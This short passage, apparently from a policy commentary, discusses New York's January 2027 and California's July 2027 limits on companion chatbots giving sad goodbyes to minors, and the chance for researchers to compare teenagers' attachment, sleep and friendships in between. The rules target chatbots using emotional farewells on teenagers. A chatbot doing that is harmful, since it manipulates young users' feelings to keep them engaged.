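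From 1 January 2027, New York will ban companion chatbots from saying sad goodbyes to minors. California's restrictions start six months later, on 1 July. In between, teenagers in the two states should be using similar products under different rules, so researchers who start a survey now could compare how the teenagers' attachment, sleep and friendships change. That comparison won't be possible if providers find it simpler to change the product nationwide in January, although many more teenagers would then get the new version early.
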